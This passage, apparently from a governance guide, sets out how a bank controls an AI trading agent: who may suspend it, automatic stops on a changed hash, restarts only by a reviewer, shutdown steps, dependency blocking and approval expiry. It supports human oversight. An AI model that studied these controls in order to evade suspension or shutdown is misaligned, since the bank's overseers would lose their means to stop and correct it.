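These thresholds are judgments, and another bank could reasonably choose different ones. The desk and the reviewer should set them before the first live trade, for the same reason they set pass marks before the tests. Loosening a threshold after an alarm should require the reviewer's consent.

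### Who may suspend the agent

Suspending the example agent by mistake does little harm, since the manager can rebalance the portfolio by hand. The bank should therefore let the manager, his deputy, the reviewer and the duty officer in operations each stop it without asking anyone. Software should also stop it automatically on a clear-cut signal, such as a changed hash. Only the reviewer should be able to restart it, after reading a written account of the cause, because the head of the desk might end a suspension early to take a good trading opportunity.

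Shutting down an agent involves more than stopping the model. National Law Review advises banks to check that they can revoke an agent's access, preserve its prompts and logs, reverse unauthorised actions and keep critical operations going by other means. The example desk should cancel waiting orders first and save the logs before it reverses any trades, because selling a mistaken purchase in a hurry could also be a mistake.

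The bank also needs to know which other systems use the agent's output. Narayanan and Nagaraj's method keeps a map of these dependencies and blocks everything downstream of a failure. In their simulation of 17 agents, when one agent failed, the method blocked the six that depended on it and left the other ten running. They designed the method to do this, so the simulation doesn't show whether a real bank's map would be complete.

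Shutting down an agent that blocks fraudulent payments could do more harm than the fault itself. The bank could instead narrow the agent's permissions or switch to an older set of rules, and it should test that fallback in advance.

A suspension does not always end the approval. If a news supplier's outage caused the suspension and the agent behaved as its purpose statement required, the reviewer can restart the same configuration once the supplier recovers. If the agent caused it, the repair creates a new configuration, and the desk must complete a partial retest or obtain a new approval, depending on the change.

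The approval ends outright if the vendor withdraws the tested model or the desk finds that one of its main assumptions is false. It should also have an expiry date, because the bank may not notice every event that should trigger a renewal. The pilot approval expires on the 63rd trading day. A later full approval could last a year, after which the order system would reject the agent's orders until the reviewer signed again.
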